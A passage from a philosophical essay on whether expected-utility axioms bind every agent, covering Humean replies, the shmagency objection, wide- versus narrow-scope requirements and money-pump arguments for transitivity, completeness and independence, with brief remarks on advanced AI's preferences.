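John Brunero (2005) argues against this use of Carroll's story. In his view, the regress just shows that instrumental rationality involves a higher-order commitment to combine willing an end with taking the necessary means. That would explain why giving Ann more ends doesn't help her, since her trouble lies in how she combines ends with means. Carroll never explains what Achilles should have said, and on either reading the regress shows only that the rule's authority doesn't come from a desire to follow it.

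### How Humeans answer

Hubin thinks that Humeans can easily escape Korsgaard's dilemma. In his example, Amelia wants a healthy relationship with her overbearing mother. She tries to keep the peace because she believes that harmony will eventually make her mother less overbearing, but only standing up to her would work. Amelia is therefore pursuing something other than what she values for its own sake, and a Humean can advise her to change course without criticising her ends. As for the norm that she should pursue what she really wants, Hubin replies that this is just the Humean view, so Humeans don't go beyond their theory by stating it.

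Hubin takes the worry he finds behind the dilemma more seriously. If reasons for means come only from reasons for ends, and nobody has a reason for their ultimate ends, then nobody seems to have reasons for the means either. Hubin answers with an analogy from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. A parking regulation might be valid because a council made it under powers granted by a statute, and the statute might be valid because it meets the society's basic test for what counts as law. The test itself is neither valid nor invalid; people in that society simply accept it. Hart compared asking whether it is valid to asking whether the standard metre bar in Paris is itself correct. In the same way, an agent's ultimate ends are just facts about its psychology, neither advisable nor inadvisable in themselves. For an action to be rationally advisable *is* for it to stand in the right relation to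 those facts.

On Hubin's view, calling an action rationally advisable means only that it best promotes the agent's ends. He accepts that this is less than we might expect and is not an endorsement. He says he would urge people with Nazi values to act against the reasons they have in this sense. The rule applies to every agent with ends, but only because of what "advisable" means, which gives nobody a weightier kind of reason to follow it.

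Finlay's answer is more radical, since he denies that there is any such norm. He argues that people must be able to break a genuine command of reason, and that it must be reasonable to expect them to follow it. He tries out several wordings of the means-end rule. "If you desire something, do what would bring it about" is unreasonable because there may be many ways of getting the same thing, we may not know that an action would work, and we have some desires that we would rather not satisfy. Someone who values world peace but believes that the only way to get it is to slaughter half the world's population needn't start killing or stop valuing peace. The wording Finlay finds reasonable is that if you intend an end and believe that a certain action is the necessary means, you should intend the action or stop intending the end.

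But he thinks nobody can violate this version of the norm. Suppose a man intends to spot the kitten on a dark floor so that he doesn't step on it, and believes he has to turn on the light. Intending to spot the kitten is intending to do what it takes, so as long as he believes it takes turning on the light, he intends to turn on the light. He knows the light will also startle the fish, but he doesn't intend to startle them, because that plays no part in spotting the kitten. On this view, the apparent norm is only a logical truth about intentions.

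The obvious objection is that people often fail in this way. Korsgaard describes a woman who wills to get over her fear of roller coasters, then walks away in terror when the moment comes. Finlay replies that by then she is no longer resolved to ride. A smoker who has resolved to quit and lights another cigarette either thinks that one more is compatible with quitting or has dropped the resolution. These readings are plausible in many cases. But if we infer a change of intention every time someone fails to act, no behaviour could count against the view. The same difficulty arose when we redescribed outcomes to save transitivity. Finlay's case therefore depends on his analysis of intention. John Broome accepts part of that analysis but, as Finlay acknowledges, still thinks this kind of irrationality is possible.

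### Norms for preferences themselves

Jean Hampton (1994), in *The Failure of Expected-Utility Theory as a Theory of Reason*, argues that expected-utility theory can't be purely instrumental, or concerned only with means to an agent's ends, because it constrains preferences themselves. She finds two views of the theory in the literature. The philosopher David Gauthier treats it as a way of carrying out the idea that reason's only role is instrumental, while Savage's work suggests that it is a formal description of reasoning rather than an instrumental one.

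A purely instrumental theory would take an agent's preferences as given and assess only her means of satisfying them. But a utility function can represent her preferences only if they satisfy the axioms. If her preferences among tea, coffee and juice form a cycle, any fault lies in those preferences rather than in her choice of means. The norm can hardly get its authority from the preferences it rules out, and she may have no separate desire to be consistent. If she has none, either the norm doesn't apply to her or its authority comes from something other than desire.

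Hampton's *The Authority of Reason*, published posthumously in 1998, extends this to instrumental reasons in general. She argues that we can't understand them without appealing to objective authority. In a passage that Finlay quotes, she says that if the authority of a hypothetical "ought" is what moves us to act rationally, then it has the same prescriptive force as a categorical one. People who find such force incredible in morality should therefore find it incredible in instrumental reasons too. If they accept it there, they lose one ground for denying that it could extend to ends, including an AI's final goals.

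Humeans can reply that a rule of logic has the same kind of authority and nobody finds that mysterious. This is a reasonable defence of the means-end rule, but to defend the axioms in the same way, Humeans would have to show that they are equally basic. Humeans can also take the moderate position that the axioms condemn only combinations of preferences and never a single one, but Broome argued that this position is unstable.

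Hampton's chapter *Expected Utility Theory and Consequentialism* examines a more promising instrumental reading, on which the theory is *globally* instrumental, meaning that it is an account of how to satisfy one preference when one has many others. She considers whether this reading is compatible with experiments in which people consistently violate the axioms. Experiments can't refute a norm by themselves, but these raise the question of whether the subjects are bad at satisfying their own preferences or have preferences that the theory excludes.

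Sergio Tenenbaum raises a similar doubt in *Rational Powers in Action II*, a post about his book on rationality. He thinks theories of instrumental rationality should require only that people pursue what they care about efficiently and coherently, without prescribing what they should care about. He calls this the Toleration Constraint and argues that decision theory violates it. Someone might want to read novels and do her job properly. She may have no view on whether reading 3,182 novels while barely meeting her professional duties is better than reading 3,181 and doing slightly more at work. Completeness requires her to have a view, if only that the two lives are equally good, but forming one does not seem to serve any of her ends.

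### Having preferences and being an agent

If the norm's authority doesn't come from desires, it might come from what it is to have desires. Donald Davidson and David Lewis both held that we can attribute beliefs and desires to someone only by finding a set of them that mostly makes sense of her behaviour. Davidson compared the transitivity of preference to that of length. If rod A came out longer than B, B longer than C, and C longer than A, we would suspect that we weren't measuring length. Likewise, if someone's choices made no sense as the pursuit of anything, we would have no grounds for saying that she had preferences. Lewis regarded decision theory, apart from its technical refinements, as a systematic statement of common sense about belief, desire and choice. On this view, anything with preferences must conform to the theory, at least roughly.

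Having preferences can require only rough conformity to the axioms. If it required perfect conformity, nobody with preferences could violate the norm, and the norm would have no authority over them. Hubin illustrates this with a king in *The Little Prince* who can't bear disobedience, so he checks an almanac and commands the sun to set only when it is about to. Nobody ever disobeys him, but he has no authority. Requiring perfect conformity would also imply that people whose preferences sometimes form a cycle have no preferences, which is plainly false. But if only rough conformity is necessary, the argument shows only that agents must roughly conform. Someone who regularly violates independence may still be coherent enough for us to interpret her, and the argument gives her no reason to remove the remaining incoherence.

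Economists sometimes treat the axioms as a definition of rational choice. Magdalena Małecka (2019), in *The normative decision theory in economics*, objects that such a theory can only define what it means to be rational, and it doesn't follow that people should behave that way. She also reports that, according to some historians, economists began to treat expected utility as mainly a normative theory only after experiments had falsified it as an explanation of behaviour, though others date the normative reading earlier.

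Another kind of constitutive argument begins with agency. Cullity and Gaut describe Peter Railton's discussion of the idea that being an agent partly consists in aiming at what one wants. On this view, an agent who asks "Why should I be interested in following the means-end rule?" undermines her own question, presumably because she is already looking for something that would serve her aims. Korsgaard makes a stronger claim, which Finlay discusses. Korsgaard argues that if I always let difficulty or dread divert me from my ends, I never really will an end. On her account, there is then no self at work beyond a succession of impulses, so I don't exist as an agent.

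In 2006 David Enoch objected that one can still ask why one should be an agent. A person who ignores the rules of chess isn't playing chess, but that gives her no reason to obey them unless she has a reason to play chess and not some similar game. Enoch imagines a "shmagent", a being as much like an agent as possible but without whatever features constitute agency. If we object that a shmagent isn't acting, it can answer that it never cared about acting. If we say that it has a reason to become an agent, we are relying on a reason that doesn't come from agency.

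A common reply is that we can decline to play chess but can't decline to be agents, since declining is something that agents do. Matthew Silverstein, in *The Shmagency Question* (2015), argues that both sides misunderstand where the authority of agency's constitutive norm comes from, and so overestimate the objection. Hille Paakkunainen, in *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism*, argues that the nature of agency could ground authoritative reasons for agents even if nobody had a reason to be one.

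These replies have some force for the means-end rule, because it is hard to imagine something that took no means to any end and was still nearly an agent. They have much less force for expected utility theory as a whole, because a being that satisfied every axiom except independence could still have goals, make plans and act on its beliefs. By any ordinary standard it would be an agent, so it could ask why it should maximise expected utility without trying to step outside agency.

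### From taking the means to maximising expected utility

Even if there is a categorical norm to take the necessary means to one's ends, it rules out very little. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone intends to go to Alaska and believes that flying there would be sufficient but not necessary. She isn't obviously incoherent if she refuses to intend to fly, since she may mean to go by sea. Nor is a student incoherent if she intends to earn a doctorate but doesn't yet intend to submit the final paperwork, as long as she trusts that she will in time. According to the encyclopedia, the philosopher Joseph Raz observes that people may very rarely have the opportunity to be incoherent in this way. Finlay concedes that it might also be irrational to take a worse means over a better one for no good reason, but the classic examples all involve people who take no sufficient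 means at all. Expected-utility theory is mostly about choosing between better and worse means.

We could strengthen the norm to require agents to take the means most likely to succeed. For an agent with a single all-or-nothing end, this is the same as maximising expected utility, because if success has a utility of 1 and failure 0, an option's expected utility is its probability of success. But most agents have several ends, or ends they can achieve to different degrees. A rule about means doesn't specify how they should weigh a good chance of a small success against a poor chance of a large one.

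A second traveller also likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. She prefers a certain trip to Bangkok to a lottery that gives a 0.8 chance of Cardiff and a 0.2 chance of Amsterdam. But she prefers a 0.4 chance of Cardiff to a 0.5 chance of Bangkok, with Amsterdam as the alternative in both cases. Mixing each of the first two options half and half with Amsterdam gives the second two, so she violates independence. No utility function fits her preferences, because with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, the first preference requires Bangkok's utility to be above 0.8 and the second requires it to be below 0.8.

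Yet she always takes any means she believes necessary to one of her ends. Perhaps she thinks certainty is worth having, but once she can't have it, she might as well try for Cardiff. This may be a mistake, but it is a different mistake from Ann's with the stove.

Dreier's regress also leaves it open that independence is only a hypothetical norm. Ann couldn't make use of a desire to follow the means-end rule, because she would have had to follow the rule in order to act on it. But the traveller already takes the means to her ends, so if she wanted her preferences to satisfy independence, she could set about changing them. The same is true of continuity. Someone who wouldn't accept even the smallest risk of death for $10 might still take every means she thinks necessary to her ends.

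One premise that would close the gap is that every agent has some end that it frustrates by violating any of the axioms. Satisfying the axioms would then be a necessary means to something every agent wants, and the means-end norm would require it of every agent who believed this, since on Finlay's wording the norm concerns the means one *believes* to be necessary. The best candidate for the end is avoiding a sure loss by one's own lights, since it is hard to imagine an agent with preferences who doesn't want that. It is difficult to show that violating an axiom leads to such a loss, and this must be shown for completeness, independence and continuity as well as transitivity.

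Defenders of the theory could instead say that the axioms are categorical norms, binding whatever ends they serve. If so, Hampton is right that the theory isn't purely instrumental, and its defenders can't appeal to the authority of the means-end rule. They would need a separate argument for each axiom, and someone convinced that cyclic preferences are irrational could still reasonably ask what is wrong with the second traveller.

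## What the requirement forbids, and whether an agent has reason to comply

Even if the axioms are categorical norms, it isn't obvious what an agent must do when its preferences violate one. Philosophers have mostly discussed this question for the means-end rule, which they state in two ways.

### Narrow scope and wide scope

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping*, someone intends to stay in power and believes that he will manage it only if he intends to kill his rival. Suppose he has no such intention. We could state the requirement he violates as follows:

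- Narrow scope: if he intends to stay in power and believes that this takes intending to kill his rival, then rationality requires him to intend to kill his rival.
- Wide scope: rationality requires him not to combine intending to stay in power, believing that this takes intending to kill his rival, and not intending to kill him.

"Scope" refers to how much of the sentence comes under "rationality requires". On the narrow version, he can comply only by forming the murderous intention. On the wide version, which John Broome defends, he can also comply by giving up power or by changing his mind about what keeping it would take. Finlay's wording, that one should intend the action or stop intending the end, has wide scope too.

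The main argument for wide scope is that narrow scope makes it too easy to create requirements. The narrow version and the two facts about the ruler's mind together entail that rationality requires him to intend murder. If people always have reason to do what rationality requires, he has a reason to intend murder just because he is set on staying in power. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. The wide version avoids it because "rationality requires that if you intend the end, you intend the means" and "you intend the end" don't together imply that rationality requires you to intend the means, unless we add a further principle that most philosophers reject.

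This argument assumes that requirements of rationality give agents reasons to comply. Someone could accept that rationality requires the ruler to intend murder but deny that this gives him any reason to do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some philosophers, including Niko Kolodny, conclude from bootstrapping that rationality doesn't supply reasons, and keep the narrow-scope reading of its requirements.

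Wide scope might not solve the problem. Joseph Raz argues that if we have reason to do something, we also have some reason to take any step that helps us do it. Forming the murderous intention would bring the ruler into line with the wide requirement, so he would have some reason to form it. Many wide-scopers reject Raz's principle in this general form. Kieran Setiya uses the more modest principle that reasons carry over to *necessary* means. If the ruler can't give up his ambition or his belief, then he can comply only by intending murder. Michael Bratman replies that the reason to be coherent comes from the value of governing oneself, and that it lapses when someone can't change the relevant attitudes. Without a reply like this, wide scope would do little to prevent bootstrapping in an agent whose final goals were fixed.

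The main argument against wide scope is that it treats every way of complying as equally good. The would-be medical student who doesn't intend to take the entrance exam could comply by deciding to take it, giving up on medicine, or ceasing to believe it is compulsory. If she gives up on medicine only because she can't be bothered to study, or persuades herself without evidence that the exam is optional, she seems to reason worse than someone who decides to take the exam. Narrow-scopers think the requirement should reflect this difference.

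Wide-scopers answer that other rules cover it, those about what we may base our attitudes on. Wishful thinking is irrational because of how the belief came about, even if it fits everything else the person thinks. This answer seems reasonable, but it implies that the means-end rule isn't a complete account of how to respond to one's own incoherence.

### Repairing a cycle of preferences

The case for wide scope is stronger when we turn to expected utility. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Johan Gustafsson (2022) describes someone choosing how much sugar to have in a drink. She can't taste the difference between one lump and two, or between two and three, so in those cases she prefers less sugar for her health. But she can taste the difference between one and three, and she has a sweet tooth. If A, B and C are the cups with one, two and three lumps, she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

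On a narrow-scope reading of transitivity, her preferences for A over B and B over C require her to prefer A to C. Her preferences for B over C and C over A require her to prefer B to A, and her preferences for C over A and A over B require her to prefer C to B. If she met all three requirements by adding these preferences, she would prefer each cup to both of the others. None of the preferences in the cycle comes before the others, so there is no obvious place to start. In the medical school case, by contrast, the intention to become a doctor comes before the intention to take the exam.

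On the wide-scope reading, she must simply not have this combination of preferences. There are thirteen ways of ranking three cups, allowing ties, that satisfy both completeness and transitivity:

- She can keep two of her preferences and reverse the third. This gives A ≻ B ≻ C, B ≻ C ≻ A or C ≻ A ≻ B.
- She can keep only one of them. There are nine such rankings, including one that puts A first and the other two cups level.
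- She can give up all three and find the cups equally good.

Some apparently smaller changes don't work. If she became indifferent between A and C and kept her other two preferences, she would still violate transitivity, because preferring A to B and B to C commits her to preferring A to C. If she stopped comparing A with C, the cycle would be gone, but she would violate completeness as well as transitivity.

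The axioms don't favour any of the thirteen rankings, though she may well have reason to. If her doctor has warned her about sugar, she should probably adopt A ≻ B ≻ C, and it would be odd to adopt C ≻ A ≻ B, which makes two lumps worse than either one or three. But those judgements come from facts about health and taste, which enter expected-utility theory only through her preferences.

The theory also doesn't determine which cup she should choose while the cycle lasts, because no utility function fits her preferences and she has nothing to maximise. She should take one lump if she settles on A ≻ B ≻ C, and three if she settles on C ≻ A ≻ B. The norm may apply to her whatever she wants, but it requires no particular choice of cup until her preferences about sugar are coherent. Similarly, a duty to keep one's promises may bind everybody and still require nothing in particular of someone who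 hasn't promised anything.

The second traveller, who preferred Bangkok when it was certain and Cardiff when it wasn't, is in the same position. She can satisfy independence by reversing either preference. If she reverses the first, she should gamble on Cardiff in both choices, and if she reverses the second, she should choose Bangkok in both.

Completeness is different because it requires agents to have certain attitudes instead of forbidding a combination of them. The ruler could comply with the means-end rule by wanting less, and the sugar drinker can end her cycle by giving up preferences. But someone with no view about how a career in dance compares with one in rural medicine must form a view to satisfy completeness, though she may rank either career first or call it a tie. So a defence of the axioms as rules against clashing attitudes doesn't obviously extend to completeness, since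 it is hard to see what her lack of a view clashes with.

Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2018), in *A Broomean model of rationality and reasoning*, show that this difference also affects whether people can reason their way to coherence. They adopt Broome's account of reasoning as forming a new attitude from attitudes one already has. For example, someone who intends to swim and believes that swimming requires undressing can reason to an intention to undress. In their model, reasoning can always bring someone to satisfy requirements of the form "if you have these attitudes, have that one too", such as transitivity. But it can't bring someone to satisfy any requirement that forbids a set of attitudes, because it adds attitudes and never removes them. If the sugar drinker reasons by transitivity, she keeps her cycle and also acquires the three opposite preferences.

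Reasoning can't in general make preferences complete either. Suppose someone prefers medicine to law and law to dance, but has no view about dance and medicine. A rule of always preferring dance to medicine would fill the gap but create a cycle. Dietrich and colleagues prove that any rules guaranteeing an attitude in cases like this will sometimes turn consistent preferences into inconsistent ones.

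They point out that if "ought" implies "can", theorists who treat the axioms as norms seem committed to thinking that people can achieve rationality, presumably by reasoning. This is a difficulty for the idea that an agent can notice a fault in her preferences and correct it by reasoning. But the result depends on Broome's view that reasoning can't end in the loss of an attitude, and Dietrich and colleagues describe other ways to lose one. For instance, reasoning might undermine the grounds for a preference, which then fades by itself. If the drinker realises that she hardly enjoys the extra sweetness, she may stop preferring three lumps to one.

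### Requirements at a time and across time

A synchronic requirement concerns attitudes an agent has at one time, while a diachronic requirement links attitudes at different times. The axioms are synchronic because they describe a single set of preferences and don't specify when the agent has each one. If the drinker ranks the cups A ≻ B ≻ C on Monday and C ≻ B ≻ A on Tuesday, she satisfies transitivity on both days, even if she changed her mind for no reason.

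The outcomes she ranks can still occur at different times. At noon today, she might prefer one lump tomorrow to three lumps next week. She violates the axioms only if the preferences she holds at noon conflict with one another. The axioms alone don't forbid an agent from later replacing one coherent set of preferences with another, so they don't establish that rationality requires it to keep its goals.

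Some philosophers think requirements of coherence should be diachronic, because reasoning takes time and we don't blame people for needing a moment to adjust to new information. It is hard to specify how long they should get. Making the requirement diachronic also tends to undo wide scope. Suppose rationality requires the would-be medical student either not to intend on Monday to study medicine or to intend on Tuesday to take the exam. If she did intend on Monday to study medicine, she can't change that on Tuesday, so she can comply only by intending to take the exam.

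There may still be separate requirements across time. Broome and Bratman, for example, think that we shouldn't abandon intentions arbitrarily. But an agent could satisfy all four axioms at every moment and still violate that requirement, so anyone who criticises an agent for changing its preferences has to defend a further norm.

### Why be coherent?

Darwall's case of Jo and the cleaver suggested that even if breaking the axioms is irrational (claim (b)), it doesn't follow that every agent has reason to maximise expected utility (claim (c)). In *Why Be Rational?* (2005), Kolodny asks what reason there could be to comply with coherence requirements at all.

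If being rational were just a matter of responding correctly to reasons, we would trivially always have reason to be rational, as a review of Benjamin Kiesewetter's 2017 book *The Normativity of Rationality* points out. But the axioms only relate preferences to one another, so the sugar drinker could satisfy them by adopting a ranking she has good reason to avoid.

Kolodny also doubts that coherence could serve as a reason when someone deliberates. We normally believe things because of the evidence, not because they would fit our other beliefs. Likewise, someone deciding between one lump and three thinks about taste and health. It would be strange for her to prefer one lump because that would make her preferences coherent.

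On Kolodny's own account, requirements of rationality only *seem* to give us reasons. He takes rationality to be coherence between our attitudes and our beliefs about what we have reason to think or do. If someone believes she has conclusive reason to apologise, rationality requires her to intend to apologise. She will think she has a reason to apologise, but she may be wrong. Claim (c) would then seem true to her without being true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that some incoherent people have no relevant beliefs about reasons. The sugar drinker could be one of them, since she may have three preferences and no opinion about what she ought to prefer. The account also doesn't explain why calling *someone else* irrational sounds like a serious criticism.

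Broome (2007) is more cautious. He asks whether the fact that rationality requires something is a reason to do it, or at least shows that there is a reason, and finds no satisfactory argument for either. He also rejects the idea that rationality is just responding correctly to reasons. In one of his examples, Lois has a decisive reason not to eat a piece of fish because it contains salmonella, but she has no idea that anything is wrong with it, so she isn't irrational if she eats it. Defenders of the idea reply that rationality only concerns reasons that our evidence makes available to us. Broome treats rationality as one source of requirements among many, along with morality, prudence, fashion and Catholicism, and leaves open whether we really ought to do what it requires. On his view (b) could be true while (c) remained unproven, and expected-utility theory might have no more authority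 than the rule about third-person invitations had for Foot's indifferent guest.

Nicholas Southwood thinks it is a mistake to look for a further justification. H. A. Prichard argued in 1912 that "Why be moral?" has no answer outside morality and doesn't need one, and Southwood takes the same view of "Why be rational?" If Southwood is right and (b) is true, (c) follows without further argument. But Prichard relied on moral obligations being self-evident, and critics doubt that requirements of coherence are. It is hardly self-evident that the second traveller has a reason to revise her preferences about Cardiff and Bangkok.

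Another reply is that incoherence is a sign that something else has gone wrong. Kiesewetter and others argue that when attitudes clash, reasons can't support all of them. Our evidence could never support both believing that it is raining and believing that it isn't, so someone with both beliefs must have at least one that she shouldn't have. Similarly, an accountant whose totals don't match knows that one of the entries contains a mistake, and her reason to correct that entry is the mistake itself. If this view is right, an agent with cyclic preferences always has reason to change something, though it has no reason to be coherent for the sake of coherence. That is weaker than (c), but it would still give the axioms some authority.

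The difficulty is that reasons sometimes permit more than one attitude. Suppose you may either go to the supermarket or stay at home, and you know that going means getting on your bike. You may intend to go, and you may not intend to get on your bike, but you shouldn't do both. The clash doesn't show that either attitude is mistaken by itself. Kiesewetter replies that you have a reason not to keep intentions you won't carry out, since they tend to waste time and effort.

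A reply of this kind may not work for preferences. If someone's reasons leave it open how to rank dance, medicine and law, three preferences that are each permissible could form a cycle. Her reasons might also leave her free to have no view about how dance and medicine compare, in which case her incomplete preferences wouldn't be a sign of a mistake. The view has even less to offer Humeans such as Hubin. They think that nobody has reasons for their ultimate ends, so a cycle among those ends couldn't show that an agent had overlooked a reason for one.

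The remaining strategy is to find something that coherence always promotes and that every agent has reason to want. The encyclopedia lists several candidates, including governing oneself and being intelligible to other people, and concludes that none has clearly met both conditions. Someone could presumably govern herself well and make sense to her friends despite a small cycle in her preferences about sugar. Avoiding a certain loss, as judged by the agent's own preferences, remains the best candidate, if violating any one of the axioms really does expose an agent to such a loss.

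## Money pumps and the case for each axiom

The usual way to argue that violating the axioms leads to a certain loss is to construct a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it worse off. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson tries to construct one for every axiom. The agents in his examples know from the start which offers they will get, because losing out to someone who knows more than you needn't be a sign of irrationality. They also have to lose something they care about, since Gustafsson sees nothing irrational in giving away unwanted money.

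### Transitivity

The sugar drinker prefers one lump to two, two lumps to three, and three lumps to one. Suppose she has the cup with one lump. A trader offers to swap it for the cup with three, then to swap three for two, and then to swap two for one if she pays a penny. If she considers the offers one at a time, each swap gives her something she prefers, so she accepts them all. She then has the cup she started with and a penny less, and the trader can repeat the offers.

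But she knows about all three offers in advance, so she can use backward induction, which means working out what she would do at the last choice and using that to decide the earlier ones:

1. At the third offer she would pay the penny, because she prefers one lump to two by more than a penny.
2. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave her with one lump and a penny less. Refusing it would leave her with three lumps, which she prefers, so she would refuse.
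3. Accepting the first offer would therefore leave her with three lumps, which she prefers to one. She accepts it and then stops trading.

She has lost nothing, even though her preferences still form a cycle. In 2020 Gustafsson and the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz published a pump that works on people who look ahead, because the trader asks for the payment first. The drinker again starts with one lump, and accepting any of the following offers ends the trading:

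1. She can pay a penny and keep her cup.
2. If she refuses, she can swap her cup for two lumps.
3. If she refuses again, she can swap her cup for three lumps.

At the last offer she would take three lumps. So at the second offer she would be choosing between two lumps and three, and she would take two. At the first offer she is therefore choosing between two lumps and one lump minus a penny, and she pays the penny. She could have kept her cup for free by refusing every offer. If small payments to her wouldn't change her preferences, a longer version of the scheme would take more than $1,000,000 from her.

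Some critics object that backward induction assumes people would still trust their own rationality after choosing irrationally. This pump doesn't need that assumption. If the drinker could reach the third offer without making a mistake, she would take three lumps there, so refusing two lumps would have been a mistake after all. The same reasoning then shows that refusing to pay the penny would be a mistake.

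She could still escape the pump by redescribing the outcomes. Perhaps she dislikes having one lump minus a penny when she could have had the lump for free, and would rather have two lumps than that. Gustafsson limits such redescription much as Broome does, because he thinks it is irrational to care about avoiding money pumps for its own sake. So the money-pump argument for transitivity still depends on norms about what one may prefer.

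Transitivity also forbids some patterns that aren't cycles of strict preference. Suppose someone prefers A to B and B to C, but finds C and A equally good. She needn't swap A for C at the last offer, so the pump may fail. Gustafsson deals with this by offering her three tickets, whose prizes depend on the colour of a ball:

| | Red | White | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket 1 | A | B | C |
| Ticket 2 | B | C | A |
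| Ticket 3 | C | A | B |

Ticket 1 gives her something at least as good as ticket 2 whatever the colour, and something better if the ball is red. If she prefers it for that reason, she should also prefer ticket 2 to ticket 3, which is worse if the ball is blue, and ticket 3 to ticket 1, which is worse if the ball is white. She now has a cycle of strict preferences over tickets, and the trader can use the original scheme. But this works only if she can compare C with A. If she can't, the argument for transitivity has to rely on an argument for completeness.

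### Completeness

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley describes a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone might prefer neither. To find out whether she thinks they are equally good, we can add a dollar to the egg. An extra dollar would break a tie between two pots of ten dollar bills. If she still prefers neither the egg with the dollar nor the album, she doesn't regard the egg and the album as equally good. She has what decision theorists call a preferential gap, which violates completeness.

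The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a simple pump for such a person in 1997. The person starts with the egg, and a trader offers to swap it for the album. If she accepts, the trader offers to return the egg for the album plus a dollar. She has no preference between the egg and the album, or between the album and the egg minus a dollar, so she might accept both offers and pay a dollar for the egg she started with. But her preferences don't make her accept both, and she loses nothing if she refuses either one.

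Gustafsson agrees that a pump of this kind is too weak, and tries to strengthen it in two steps. First, he argues that it would be irrational to swap the egg for the album at all. Making both trades is irrational, he says, so at least one of them must be. It must be the first trade, because by the second the free egg is gone and she has no preference between the options that remain. Since the rationality of a choice can't depend on what the agent actually does later, the swap is irrational even if she then keeps the album, and she should refuse it as a precaution.

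Gustafsson's second step is to exploit that precaution. The owner of the egg now faces four offers, and accepting any of them ends the trading:

1. She can pay a dollar and keep the egg.
2. If she refuses, she can pay two dollars and keep the egg.
3. If she refuses, she can swap the egg for the album.
4. If she refuses, she can swap the egg for the album and also pay a dollar. Refusing this too leaves her with the egg for free.

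She has no preference between the two results of the fourth offer, so she might end up paying a dollar for the album. The third offer would give her the album for nothing, and she doesn't prefer anything she could get by refusing it, so she would accept it as a precaution. So at the second offer she would be choosing between the egg minus two dollars and the album, and might choose either. She pays one dollar at the start to avoid the risk of paying two.

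Thornley answers that she can adopt a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. In Chang's case, she can swap the egg for the album, but then she won't pay to get the egg back. In Gustafsson's, if she has refused to pay one dollar for the egg, she won't pay two, and if she has refused the free album, she won't pay for it. She can therefore safely refuse the first offer and will finish with either the egg or the album at no cost.

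Thornley also argues that this policy never makes the agent act against her preferences. Suppose the policy forbade one option for being worse than something she had turned down, and left her only with an option she liked even less. By the transitivity of strict preference, both would be worse than what she had turned down, so she would have avoided that position if she had looked ahead.

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) formalises this as a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each point, the agent may pick any plan it still finds acceptable, unless that plan was worse at an earlier point than another plan it still finds acceptable. Petersen proves that agents following this rule never accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain, even when they are uncertain about the world. Their preferences needn't be transitive, as long as they contain no cycle that includes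 a strict preference.

Gustafsson objects to policies of this kind mainly because they give weight to sunk costs. Suppose the owner of the egg has reached the fourth offer. Her reason not to pay a dollar for the album is that she could have had it for free earlier, but she no longer can. So Gustafsson sees nothing irrational in paying. He denies only that rationality requires her to follow the policy, not that she could follow it. If rationality doesn't require it, she may pay for something she could have had for free without being irrational when she pays.

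This matters less for Thornley, who wants to show that we can't infer from money pumps that advanced AI will have complete preferences. For that, Thornley needs only a policy that such a system could reliably follow. As a defence of a norm, Gustafsson's argument also implies that someone who is certain she will keep the album would be irrational to swap the egg for it, even though she likes the album no less and pays nothing. Gustafsson admits that this may seem puzzling, but it looks like a good reason to doubt one of his premises.

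Other critics think the policy completes the agent's preferences in a different way. In *Why Not Subagents*, John Wentworth and David Lorell claim that incomplete preferences do lead to dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if it leaves the agent worse off than an available alternative would in some way it cares about, and no better off in any other. In the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth objects that Petersen's agent picks a plan at the start and then behaves as though its preferences were complete.

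Petersen replies that one choice doesn't reveal a preference. Offered an egg, an egg plus a dollar, and an album, the agent might choose the album today and the egg plus a dollar tomorrow. Petersen also imagines a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it still doesn't prefer hay to water. Wentworth is concerned with what a machine will actually do, and there the objection may have some force. But completeness is a condition on preferences, and an agent doesn't satisfy it by acting for a while as if it had a preference.

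Other arguments for completeness don't involve trading. Suppose one ticket yields the egg plus a dollar on heads and the album plus a dollar on tails, while another yields the album on heads and the egg on tails. The first gives the same chances of slightly better prizes. Yet however the coin lands, its owner won't prefer her prize to the one the other ticket would have given her. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that she must prefer the first ticket anyway.

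Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, proves that when preferences over a rich enough range of options are incomplete, independence conflicts with another plausible principle. The principle is that if you prefer one lottery to another, you must prefer some prize in the first to some prize in the second. People with incomplete preferences may have to give up one of these two principles as well as completeness. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, think the theory should change instead, because incomplete preferences are very common in ordinary life.

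Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms also assume completeness. Thornley concludes that if completeness fails, money pumps haven't established any of those axioms. This is slightly too strong, because the pump against cycles of strict preference doesn't assume completeness, and neither does the simplest pump against violations of independence.

### Independence

The second traveller preferred going to Bangkok for certain over a 0.8 chance of Cardiff, but preferred a 0.4 chance of Cardiff over a 0.5 chance of Bangkok. In each gamble, she would otherwise go to Amsterdam. Suppose she holds a ticket from a travel company, which will first toss a fair coin. She goes to Amsterdam if it lands tails, and gets a 0.8 chance of Cardiff and a 0.2 chance of Amsterdam if it lands heads. Her overall chance of Cardiff is therefore 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

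The company tells her about two offers. Before the toss, she can pay a penny to make the ticket final. If she doesn't, and the coin lands heads, she can exchange her 0.8 chance of Cardiff for a certain trip to Bangkok. What she does depends on how she handles choices over time. A naive chooser picks the plan with the best overall prospect, without asking whether she will stick to it. A sophisticated chooser uses backward induction. A resolute chooser picks the best plan and carries it out, even if she would later have chosen differently without a plan.

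| | Before the toss | After heads | Overall prospect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | refuses to pay, planning to gamble on Cardiff | switches to Bangkok | 0.5 chance of Bangkok |
| Sophisticated | pays the penny | has no choice left | 0.4 chance of Cardiff, minus a penny |
| Resolute | refuses to pay, planning to gamble on Cardiff | gambles on Cardiff | 0.4 chance of Cardiff |

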